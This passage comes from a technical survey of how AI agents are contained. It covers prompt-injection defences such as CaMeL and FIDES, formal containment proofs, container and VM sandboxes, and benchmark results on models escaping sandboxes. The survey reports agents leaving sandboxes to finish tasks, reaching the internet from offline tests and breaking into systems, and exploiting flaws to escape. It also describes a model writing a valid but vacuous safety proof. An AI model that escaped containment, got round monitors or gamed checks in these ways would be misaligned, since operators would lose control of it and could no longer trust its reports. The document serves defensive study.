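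No procedure can always correctly determine whether running a program R on input D would harm people. Suppose one could, and call it Harm(R, D). For any program T and input I, we could build a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T stops. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every T and I. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise, and they conclude that a superintelligent machine isn't containable.

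The proof is correct, but it applies to a perfect judge of all possible programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers containment unlikely to succeed, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. A monitor doesn't have to be a perfect judge, because it can refuse everything it can't clear. All it needs is that

C(R, D) = allow only if R is harmless on D,

and a monitor that refuses everything satisfies this. More useful ones exist as well. With proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding such a proof may be very hard or impossible, but checking one is routine.

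The theorem implies that any checker that never accepts a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only a finite number, somebody could add those programs to a list of exceptions, and the result would be a checker that classifies every program correctly, which the theorem rules out.

A monitor that watches a program as it runs can block a harmful step without having to predict it. Given HaltHarm, it can let T run for as long as T takes, and block the harmful step if the program reaches it. This works only if the monitor can recognise the harm. In the proof, harm is a single labelled operation, but in a company it might be a hundred payments of $499, each of which the monitor allows. To prevent that, the designer has to forbid a broader class of actions, including some useful ones.

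Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way. Even if they are right about the machine, the check around it can be simple, because code that compares a payment with $500 works the same way whether a spreadsheet or a superintelligence requested the payment. The difficulty is finding simple checks that still let the machine do useful work.

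### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

One broad rule is that text from outsiders must never determine what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that enforce this rule but differ in how much the agent can still do.

In the most restrictive design, the model only translates a request into an item on a fixed menu, such as "send the customer a link to their last order". The model never sees the result, so text in the result can't influence it.

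A less restrictive design has the model write its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can still change what the email says, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan is already fixed.

Willison proposed a further separation in 2023, with two models and some ordinary code between them:

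1. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use. It never sees untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.
3. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
4. The privileged model can ask for an action that uses the variable, such as sending an email to the address in it. The code fills in the value when it carries out the action.

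The injected text never reaches the model that has the tools, but the value in the variable may still be wrong. In the invoice example, the quarantined model would extract the fraudster's bank account number from a forged invoice. To guard against this, the code has to track where each value came from.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, enforces rules with code outside the model. Its privileged model writes a plan as a small program. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and who may see it, and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call.

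Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed another such system, FIDES, and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

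Code checks the labels before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, identify two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- Trusted action: allow the call only if the model's context contained nothing untrusted when it decided to make the call. Any arguments that matter, such as a recipient's address, must be trusted too.
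- Permitted flow: allow data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's top email to an attacker. If the planning model read the emails directly, its context would become untrusted and the code would no longer let it take consequential actions. FIDES can instead put the emails in a variable and have a quarantined model write the summary into another variable. The planning model's context stays trusted, so it can still send the summary to the manager. Although the injected instruction might spoil the summary, it can't change who receives it.

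Some tasks, such as "Do the jobs on my to-do list", require the planning model to see untrusted data. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, but FIDES allows this in two ways. The planning model can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. It can also open the variable and read everything, but then its context becomes untrusted and the code restricts what it may do next.

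The decision to block uses only the labels and the policy, so no wording in an email can change it. The company still has to trust the tools, the user and whoever assigns the labels. These designs treat the user's messages as trusted, so they wouldn't have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted in a stranger's prompt. Under the policies that Kolluri and colleagues use, an agent may send data out if the call satisfies either rule, and the request to send the credentials would have satisfied one because it came from a trusted source.

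### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with instructions injected into the data. FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on, but with the policies off, every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through. Separating the models was therefore not enough without the policy checks.

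Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because it hides data in variables.

The comparison with an unprotected agent is less flattering. According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider this comparison unfair, because the protected agents had to work without any human approval, while the unprotected ones could act as if someone had approved everything. In practice, many companies make an unprotected agent ask before each consequential action. So Kolluri and colleagues also counted how many approvals each agent would need, and how many tasks it could complete without any. With the model o3-mini, they found:

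| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, their own improvement on FIDES, tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well lose less performance.

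The drawbacks can disappear when a task doesn't depend on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that post comments or vote on simulated websites, where attackers had planted instructions in other people's posts. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks succeeded against the basic agent, depending on the model and the site. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent.

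Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to vouch for a document instead of for each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. But if the email contains an injected instruction, carelessly approving the email makes that instruction trusted too. The study assumes that users would review such requests and stop the harmful ones, which most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment failed to do. Asking less often probably helps, but any decision the code passes to a person has only best-effort protection.

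### A proof that covers every action

The code that checks labels can itself have bugs. Moon and Varshney propose containment verification, which means proving that the layer between the model and its tools enforces its policy regardless of what the model does.

The model can act only through a typed interface, a fixed list of kinds of action, each with specified arguments. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the model as a procedure that returns an action but has no code. Since Dafny has no information about how the procedure chooses, it accepts a proof only if it holds for every action the interface can express.

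The theorem concerns a sequence of steps. At step i, the system is in state sᵢ and the model requests action aᵢ. The layer responds with a boundary event eᵢ, which is either an effect on the outside world or a refusal, and the system moves to state sᵢ₊₁. The policy Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true if the step is acceptable. There are two premises:

- A simplified model of the layer satisfies its version of the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
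- The detailed model of the layer refines the simplified one. They start in matching states, every detailed step has a matching simplified step with the same action, and whenever the simplified step satisfies its policy, the detailed step does too.

The conclusion is that

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every i and every sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, …

The proof matches each run of the detailed model, step by step, with a run of the simplified model that uses the same actions. The simplified run satisfies its policy at every step because the first premise covers all sequences, and the match implies the same for the detailed run. However capable the AI model is, it can only choose a sequence of actions at this interface, and the proof covers every such sequence.

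Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to a real agent only if everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the checked interface. They call this assumption effect exclusivity and do not prove it. It is Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor. The theorem would not cover code that runs before the monitor does, as in Claude Code's settings flaw. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath to catch whatever bypasses the interface.

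A narrow interface gives a strong guarantee, but the guarantee can become nearly worthless as the interface broadens. Many coding agents, for example, need to be able to run shell commands. If that action is permitted, the proof shows only that the agent used the shell as permitted, and the command itself could do almost anything.

After the proof, people still have to trust:

- the policy, and the definitions that match the simplified model to the detailed one,
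- the assumption that every outside effect goes through the interface,
- Dafny's proof checker and compiler,
- the code that turns the model's output into a typed action.

The list doesn't include the model, its training or its prompts. Such a proof doesn't establish how closely it matches the program that actually runs.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. All three limits are safety properties in Schneider's sense. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. A larger interface, with dozens of actions, would need correspondingly more proof.

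The experiment also produced a proof that was valid but useless. For some runs, the researchers let the model see PocketFlow's code while it wrote the safety properties. In one application, the standard template had no suitable place to record the action that mattered. The model left a field of the template empty, and a rule of the form "every recorded item is permitted" is true when there are no recorded items. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three further checks the researchers had designed to catch bad specifications. Hiding the code from the model prevented this failure, but Moon and Varshney conclude that their pipeline needs another check.

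### Proofs about leaks

Even with a sound proof and a sensible policy, secrets can leak through permitted actions, because confidentiality isn't a property of single steps. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, addresses this by comparing two agents that follow the same plan under the same monitor. The real agent's model may obey injected instructions, while the reference agent's model never does. The real agent is relatively secure if any two secrets that an attacker can distinguish by injecting instructions could also be distinguished through some input to the reference agent.

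The comparison allows for intended disclosures. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, since an ordinary meeting request would have worked too. If an injected instruction makes the assistant include a password-reset code, that counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

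Dongol lets the attacker choose which text the model obeys and when, so the results don't depend on how well the model is trained. He then proves or disproves relative security for 25 small example agents. Claude models helped generate the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, and the proof checker Isabelle checked them. The main positive result concerns a fence, a monitor that withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. If the fence withdraws those tools when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, every plan is relatively secure. This holds if each injected instruction causes a single tool call, the model's schedule for obeying is fixed in advance, and the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

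Small changes in a defence can reverse the verdict:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| Withdraw it just after that read | Leaks data already in the agent's memory |
| The user approves the next use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use up the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see timing |
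| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks |
| Quarantined model, no labels | Leaks |
| Quarantined model, with labels like CaMeL's | Secure if the attacker can't see refusals, but blocks the honest reply too |
| The same labels, where the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

In the last case, the agent sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so both messages pass the label check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the number sent reveals something about those notes. Labels that follow the data miss this leak because the secret affects which message the agent sends, not what is in it. Costa and colleagues call the guarantee that label tracking can give "explicit secrecy", which doesn't cover this kind of leak. CaMeL has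 a stricter mode meant to prevent it, but Dongol hasn't analysed that mode yet.

The results also show that safe parts can combine into an unsafe agent. An email summariser doesn't leak if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but it does if it can do both. By contrast, two of Schneider's monitors running together enforce both of their policies.

"Secure" has a limited meaning here. Several of the verdicts cover only the attack in the example. A large leak can also meet the definition. If the reference agent would tell an attacker whether a password guess is right, then sending the whole password in response to an injected instruction still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could already tell any two passwords apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that excludes this, and the fence satisfies it.

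The study covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an agent that pays a forged invoice without revealing anything. It also assumes that everything reaching the model or the tools passes through the monitor, which isn't true if the agent has an unmonitored browser. Above all, it assumes that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted. A typical coding agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so it has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow, and none of these verdicts apply to it.

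## Containers and operating-system sandboxes

A monitor that lets a coding agent use a shell has little control over what each command does once it runs. In an operating-system sandbox, the agent can run almost any command, but the operating system restricts which files, processes and network connections that command can reach.

### How a container restricts a program

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel called a system call. A container restricts what the kernel will allow.

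A container limits what a program inside it can see. If the program lists the running processes, it gets only the ones in that container, and a path such as /etc leads to the container's own settings instead of the host's. Linux developers call these separate views namespaces. The operator can share a host folder with the container, but the program has no path to the host's other folders.

The kernel also withholds privileges. Root, the Linux administrator account, can normally do anything, but the kernel divides its powers into dozens of capabilities, such as loading new code into the kernel. A program can run as root inside a container and still lack the capabilities needed to change the host.

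Finally, a filter called seccomp can refuse particular system calls, which leaves a hostile program with less kernel code to attack. The filter works best when it allows only the calls that one known program needs. gVisor's developers, who maintain an open-source sandbox, point out that some system calls are so broad that a program that depends on them may be impossible to filter safely. They consider it "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" to write a reliable policy for programs nobody has seen in advance. A coding agent constantly writes new programs, so its filter has to allow a wide range of system calls.

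The kernel applies these limits to every system call, and the processor stops ordinary programs from altering the kernel, so it meets two of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. The third is that people can verify the monitor, and the kernel is far too large for that.

### One kernel for every container

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). By a common rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a system of 30 million lines would have 30,000 to 90,000 bugs. Heiser expects thousands even allowing for improvements in code since engineers came up with the rule. Many are harmless or in code that a given machine never runs, but he still counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year in the public vulnerability list kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

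*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Not every critical flaw can be exploited from inside a container, but if ten a year could be, and a company took two weeks to install each fix, its containers would be open to a published attack for up to 140 days a year.

That sum starts when a flaw becomes public, and a flaw can exist for years before then. Copy Fail entered the kernel in 2017, in code that provides encryption to other programs, and researchers disclosed it on 29 April 2026. It lets any user of an affected machine become root and may also let attackers escape from a container, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the original disclosure, lists agent sandboxes among the systems that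 most urgently need the fix.

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw in about an hour of scanning with Xint Code, an AI tool. A working exploit was circulating by 1 May, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). An engineer at Docker, which makes widely used container software, recalls that most Linux distributions had no fix ready when the flaw was disclosed. Docker's first attempt to have its own software block the flaw broke 32-bit programs.

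Containers therefore relied on a false assumption for about nine years, and their users had no way to know. A container whose filter happened to block that encryption feature would have been safe throughout, which is a good argument for strict filters even when nobody knows of a flaw.

Several similar flaws became public in 2026:

- In May, Dirty Frag gave users root on all major distributions before any of them had a patch, according to a report from The Register quoted at Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*.
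- In July came GhostLock, which lets any logged-in user become root and escape from a container, as Krčmář reports in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*.
- In August, researchers disclosed SCTPhantom, which has the same two consequences. It had been in the kernel for about 18 years, according to Antipov (2026), in *18 лет в ядре Linux*.
- In October, six more flaws became public, one of them with a working root exploit and no merged fix, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*.
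- In November, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Linux users beware*, reported on a flaw that was 12 years old.

Anthropic also exploited a flaw in the kernel's networking code, which let it run commands as root on some servers. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and Ubuntu and Red Hat still lacked fixes when The Hacker News published *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026).

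### gVisor's second layer

gVisor keeps the program away from the host's kernel by giving it a smaller substitute. The substitute, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. When code in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. If a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and doesn't involve the host.

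When the Sentry needs the host, for instance to read a shared file, it makes its own system call from a short list that by default doesn't include creating network sockets. It never forwards the program's call, so an attacker can't send the host's kernel a request designed to trigger a bug. Code in the sandbox also can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks. The developers deliberately leave out specialised features, which tend to be obscure and little tested.

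To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, the largest class of flaws in Linux. They also test it continuously with random inputs, though this testing can't prove it has no exploitable flaws.

gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and some programs won't run on it at all. gVisor's *Security Model* also lists attacks that it does little to stop. Some processors leak information through their timing, for example, and gVisor leaves that problem to the host and the hardware. An attacker might also exploit the software that starts containers and get it to start one without gVisor. And an agent in a gVisor sandbox can still misuse anything that the operator has put there.

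Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat service, and gives each session a fresh file system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends a fresh file system for each session, because a sandbox that several users share over time can carry harmful material from one user to the next.

### Testing whether models can escape

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four scenarios involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime, which sets up and starts each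 container, and six involve the kernel.

The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine and put a secret text on the virtual machine's disk. A model that could report the text had escaped the container but was still inside the virtual machine. Each model had a shell and, in most scenarios, root privileges within the container. The researchers told each model to escape but didn't say which weakness to look for, and nobody watched for attacks or tried to stop them.

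A security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5. A professional would need less than ten minutes for level 1 and one to two hours for level 5. Each model normally had five attempts per scenario, with a limit on the tokens (pieces of text) it could process in each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
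| GPT-5 nano | 2.5m | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5m | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5m | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5m | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5m | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.5m | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
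| GPT-5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100m | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100m | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100m | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100m | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it crashed the sandbox and could not continue. The benchmark therefore has little room to measure the stronger models released since.

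The four models at the bottom had 40 times as many tokens per attempt, so their lead isn't entirely due to greater ability. Across the benchmark, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. Many of the shorter attempts cost around a dollar. Opus 4.5 solved one level 5 scenario in two of its five attempts. If its true success rate was 40%, another five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one escape and would cost perhaps $5 in total.

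Some low scores reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 scored much lower than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens, often because it lacked proof that it had permission. A developer who relies on that reluctance has only a best-effort safeguard.

The benchmark can't show how often containers fail in practice, because every container in it was deliberately made vulnerable. All the weaknesses were also public, with working exploits that the models may have seen in training. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the original tests used a vulnerability that was already public. A patched, properly configured container would have none of these weaknesses, so a model would have to find a new flaw to escape, an ability the benchmark doesn't measure.

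While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models also found four unintended ways out. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used an old kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed each route when they discovered it.

### Misconfiguration and flaws in the mechanism

Of the eighteen planted weaknesses, eight are misconfigurations, in which the kernel correctly enforces settings that are too loose. For example, an operator may have given the container access to the program that controls all the other containers. The other ten are flaws in the software, which fails to enforce the limits even when the operator has set it up properly. A careful operator can avoid misconfigurations, but fixing a software flaw requires a patch, which may not exist yet.

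Models are much better at exploiting misconfigurations than software flaws. In an average of the published scores, Opus 4.5 escaped from misconfigured containers every time, but from containers with software flaws only 12% of the time. The gap was smaller for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts against misconfigurations and 37 of 50 against software flaws.

Published incidents with agents also point to misconfiguration more often. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1, during a hacking test, found a container control program left exposed on the host and used it to read protected files. In 2026 an Anthropic audit found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly offline tests and broken into real systems. InfoQ (2026) attributes these incidents to misconfigured network settings in the containers.

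These cases probably understate the danger from software flaws, since an agent that finds an easier way out doesn't need to attack the kernel. Kernel flaws may also become a more common means of escape as AI tools find them faster than distributions can ship fixes.

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, gives anecdotal evidence that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox.

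### Sandboxes in daily use

Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system's controls. Inside it, the agent can read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. Because those limits apply to every command, Claude Code doesn't need to ask permission for most of them. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Having fewer prompts should make the remaining ones more effective, because testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen.

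The kernel enforces the sandbox's limits deterministically if the kernel is sound, but the choice to apply the sandbox is best-effort. A process outside the sandbox makes that choice for each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run without the sandbox. Since the agent can read files outside the project, the network rule also has to stop it from sending passwords or other secrets to someone else. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

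In May 2026 Anthropic described the standard components in its products, including seccomp and gVisor, as dependable. The part that failed was a network proxy its own engineers had written. Well-funded, skilled attackers have been testing the standard components for years, while few people outside Anthropic had examined the proxy. This record is encouraging, but it covers only failures Anthropic knows about. Until April 2026, most users of Linux containers could also have reported no known failures in kernels that contained the Copy Fail flaw.

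The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers ordinary containers generally too weak to be a security boundary on their own. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside for further restrictions, as Marchand and colleagues report. Copy Fail supports that advice, because CERT/CC found that an attacker could use it to take over the kernel inside a virtual machine but not to reach the host directly.

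## Virtual machines and hypervisors

The guest is a virtual machine and everything in it, and the host is the physical computer it runs on. An agent that becomes root in the guest, for instance by using Copy Fail, can rewrite the guest's kernel however it likes. But to reach the host's files, or another guest on the same hardware, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in other host software that serves the guest.

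### How a hypervisor separates guest and host

When a program in the guest makes a system call, the guest's own kernel handles it, and the request never reaches the host's kernel. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, says this is why the Copy Fail flaw did not affect its customers. The flaw let a program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Containers on the same host share those copies, but each E2B virtual machine has its own.

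Memory is the next thing to separate. The addresses that a program uses are not real locations in the memory chips, so the processor translates them with the help of tables. A virtual machine needs two translations. The guest's kernel controls the first table, G, and the hypervisor controls the second, H. An address v in a guest program leads to

real location = H(G(v)).

If H points only into memory that the hypervisor has set aside for this guest, the guest cannot reach any other memory, whatever it writes in G. This holds even if an attacker takes over the guest's kernel and rewrites G. Memory translation is therefore a deterministic safeguard, as long as H is correct and the processor applies it.

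Modern processors typically do this work in hardware, according to Cyber Security News' *16-Year-Old Linux KVM Vulnerability*. KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, sometimes has to use a software method called shadow paging instead, for instance when a guest runs its own virtual machines (nested virtualisation). KVM then merges the two tables into one that maps v directly to H(G(v)), and it must correct the merged table whenever the guest changes G. A bookkeeping error can leave the guest with access to memory that the host now uses for something else.

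The guest also needs devices, which software on the host usually imitates. To send a network packet, the guest writes it to its own memory and signals an imitation network card. A program on the host then reads the packet and passes it on. That program must safely handle anything the guest sends, including data designed to trigger a bug. If it doesn't, the guest may gain control of a program outside the virtual machine.

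Escapes tend to start in this shared software, because there is a lot of it and the guest chooses its input. Trail of Bits notes that a virtual machine is of little use without some sharing. People want to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and nearly always give it a network connection. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude, after a few prompts, found a way to escape from guest to host through an imitation graphics card in QEMU, a widely used program that supplies virtual machines with devices.

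### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, Trail of Bits researcher Artem Dinaburg tested a preview of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*. He told an agent to break out of the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox and read a particular file on the host. The virtual machine ran on QEMU and KVM on his own development computer, which used Debian 12, an older Linux release. After each round, he made the host harder to attack.

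| Host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, kernel not up to date | One flaw, disclosed a few weeks earlier | Host crashed after about an hour |
| Debian 12, kernel fully updated | One disclosed flaw and one bug that nobody had labelled a security flaw, both still in Debian's packages | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, built with only the features he needed | Three zero-days, and one flaw with a fix that Debian's kernel lacked | Escape |
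| Firecracker in place of QEMU | Kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed | Host crashed, no escape |

The post's opening says the agent escaped three times, but the agent completed only two escapes. In the first attempt, labeled Escape 0, the exploit crashed the host before the agent could read the file. Of the completed escapes, only the second, Escape 2, needed zero-days.

Dinaburg has no doubt that the agent would have got the first exploit to work with more revision. He also writes that no public exploit existed and that the agent had built its own. But Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, reported in July that somebody had published a demonstration that lets a guest crash the host. The agent's version did about as much, so this round is weaker evidence of its skill than the two that followed.

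Some of the conditions helped the agent. Dinaburg expected crashes, so he started it on the host and let it connect to the virtual machine from there. He accepted that it might cheat, since he could audit the final exploit. When the host froze, he restarted the computer and the agent carried on. An agent running inside the guest would have stopped when the host froze, and its operator would probably have noticed. Starting on the host may also have made it easier for the agent to learn which software it had to exploit.

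The host also ran with its processor mitigations off. These kernel settings stop programs from reading each other's memory through side effects of how the processor works. The agent noticed and tried to exploit this, but the method was too unreliable and the final exploit chain didn't use it, so turning the mitigations on would not have blocked that chain.

The last QEMU run took about 12 hours. The agent gave up on several approaches, read source code and research papers, and started many helper agents. Dinaburg mainly helped by restarting the computer.

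Across the three QEMU rounds, the agent found or used eleven flaws. Eight were in software that was there to share something with the guest. Of these, four were in libslirp, the library that connected the virtual machine to the network, and Dinaburg hadn't known what libslirp was. Three were in QEMU's emulated hardware, and one was in a print server on the host that the guest could reach over the network. The remaining three flaws were in KVM.

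The agent couldn't use all of the flaws, partly because somebody had set up the systems in ways that blocked two of them, without knowing they were there. One was in the QEMU code that draws the screen, and this machine had no display. The other, in the print server, would have let the agent overwrite files with full privileges, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files each program can access, blocked access to the ones the agent needed.

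### Firecracker and the kernel underneath

Firecracker is an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. It emulates very few devices, to keep the attack surface small. The hosting company Vercel describes microVMs as the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. According to The Stack, a technology news site, code could still escape through the hypervisor's interface, the program that runs the microVM, or the emulated storage and networking devices.

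Dinaburg thinks his agent might have escaped from Firecracker with more time, but he calls it a "substantially harder target" than QEMU. The flaws that let the agent crash the host were in the Linux kernel. Firecracker is small partly because it leaves much of the work to KVM and the rest of the host's kernel. Its trusted computing base therefore includes the kernel that makes containers weak, although a guest can reach far less of it than a container can.

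In October 2026 a flaw turned up in host code that guests can reach. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a $1 million hacking challenge that Vercel set for its sandboxes, which run on Firecracker. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw is in the host kernel's networking code and that a guest could send specially made packets to read the host's memory, crash the host or run code on it. The kernel's maintainers rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

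Vercel confirmed the memory leak on its live service. Each packet leaked about 32 bytes, so leaking a megabyte would take around 31,000 packets, and nothing stopped the guest from sending more. Nobody in the challenge showed that they could read a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo crashed and took over hosts only in his own laboratory, on machines set up to match Vercel's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results.

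The firm found no misconfiguration and considered Vercel's sandbox better hardened than the industry norm. Firecracker's own code was not at fault either. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* has since reported a full breakout, so the August result is no longer evidence that Firecracker can contain a capable agent on an unpatched host.

AI has also found flaws in hypervisor programs written in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors, as Go does for gVisor. Code that works directly with hardware has to use raw memory addresses, so the programmer must switch off the protection there. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a bug in such an unprotected section of a program used in production to run virtual machines. The bug let a guest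 write into the memory of a process on the host. An attacker could easily use it to crash the host, but the model could not turn it into a working escape.

Carlini and colleagues don't name the program. On the same day, AWS announced in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) that it had fixed a flaw of the same kind in Firecracker, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. This may be the flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe. It could let an attacker crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, run code on the host. It affected only an optional feature that is off by default, and it did not affect any AWS service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the Firecracker flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 on the newer of two scales and 7.5 on the older.

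### Sixteen years in KVM

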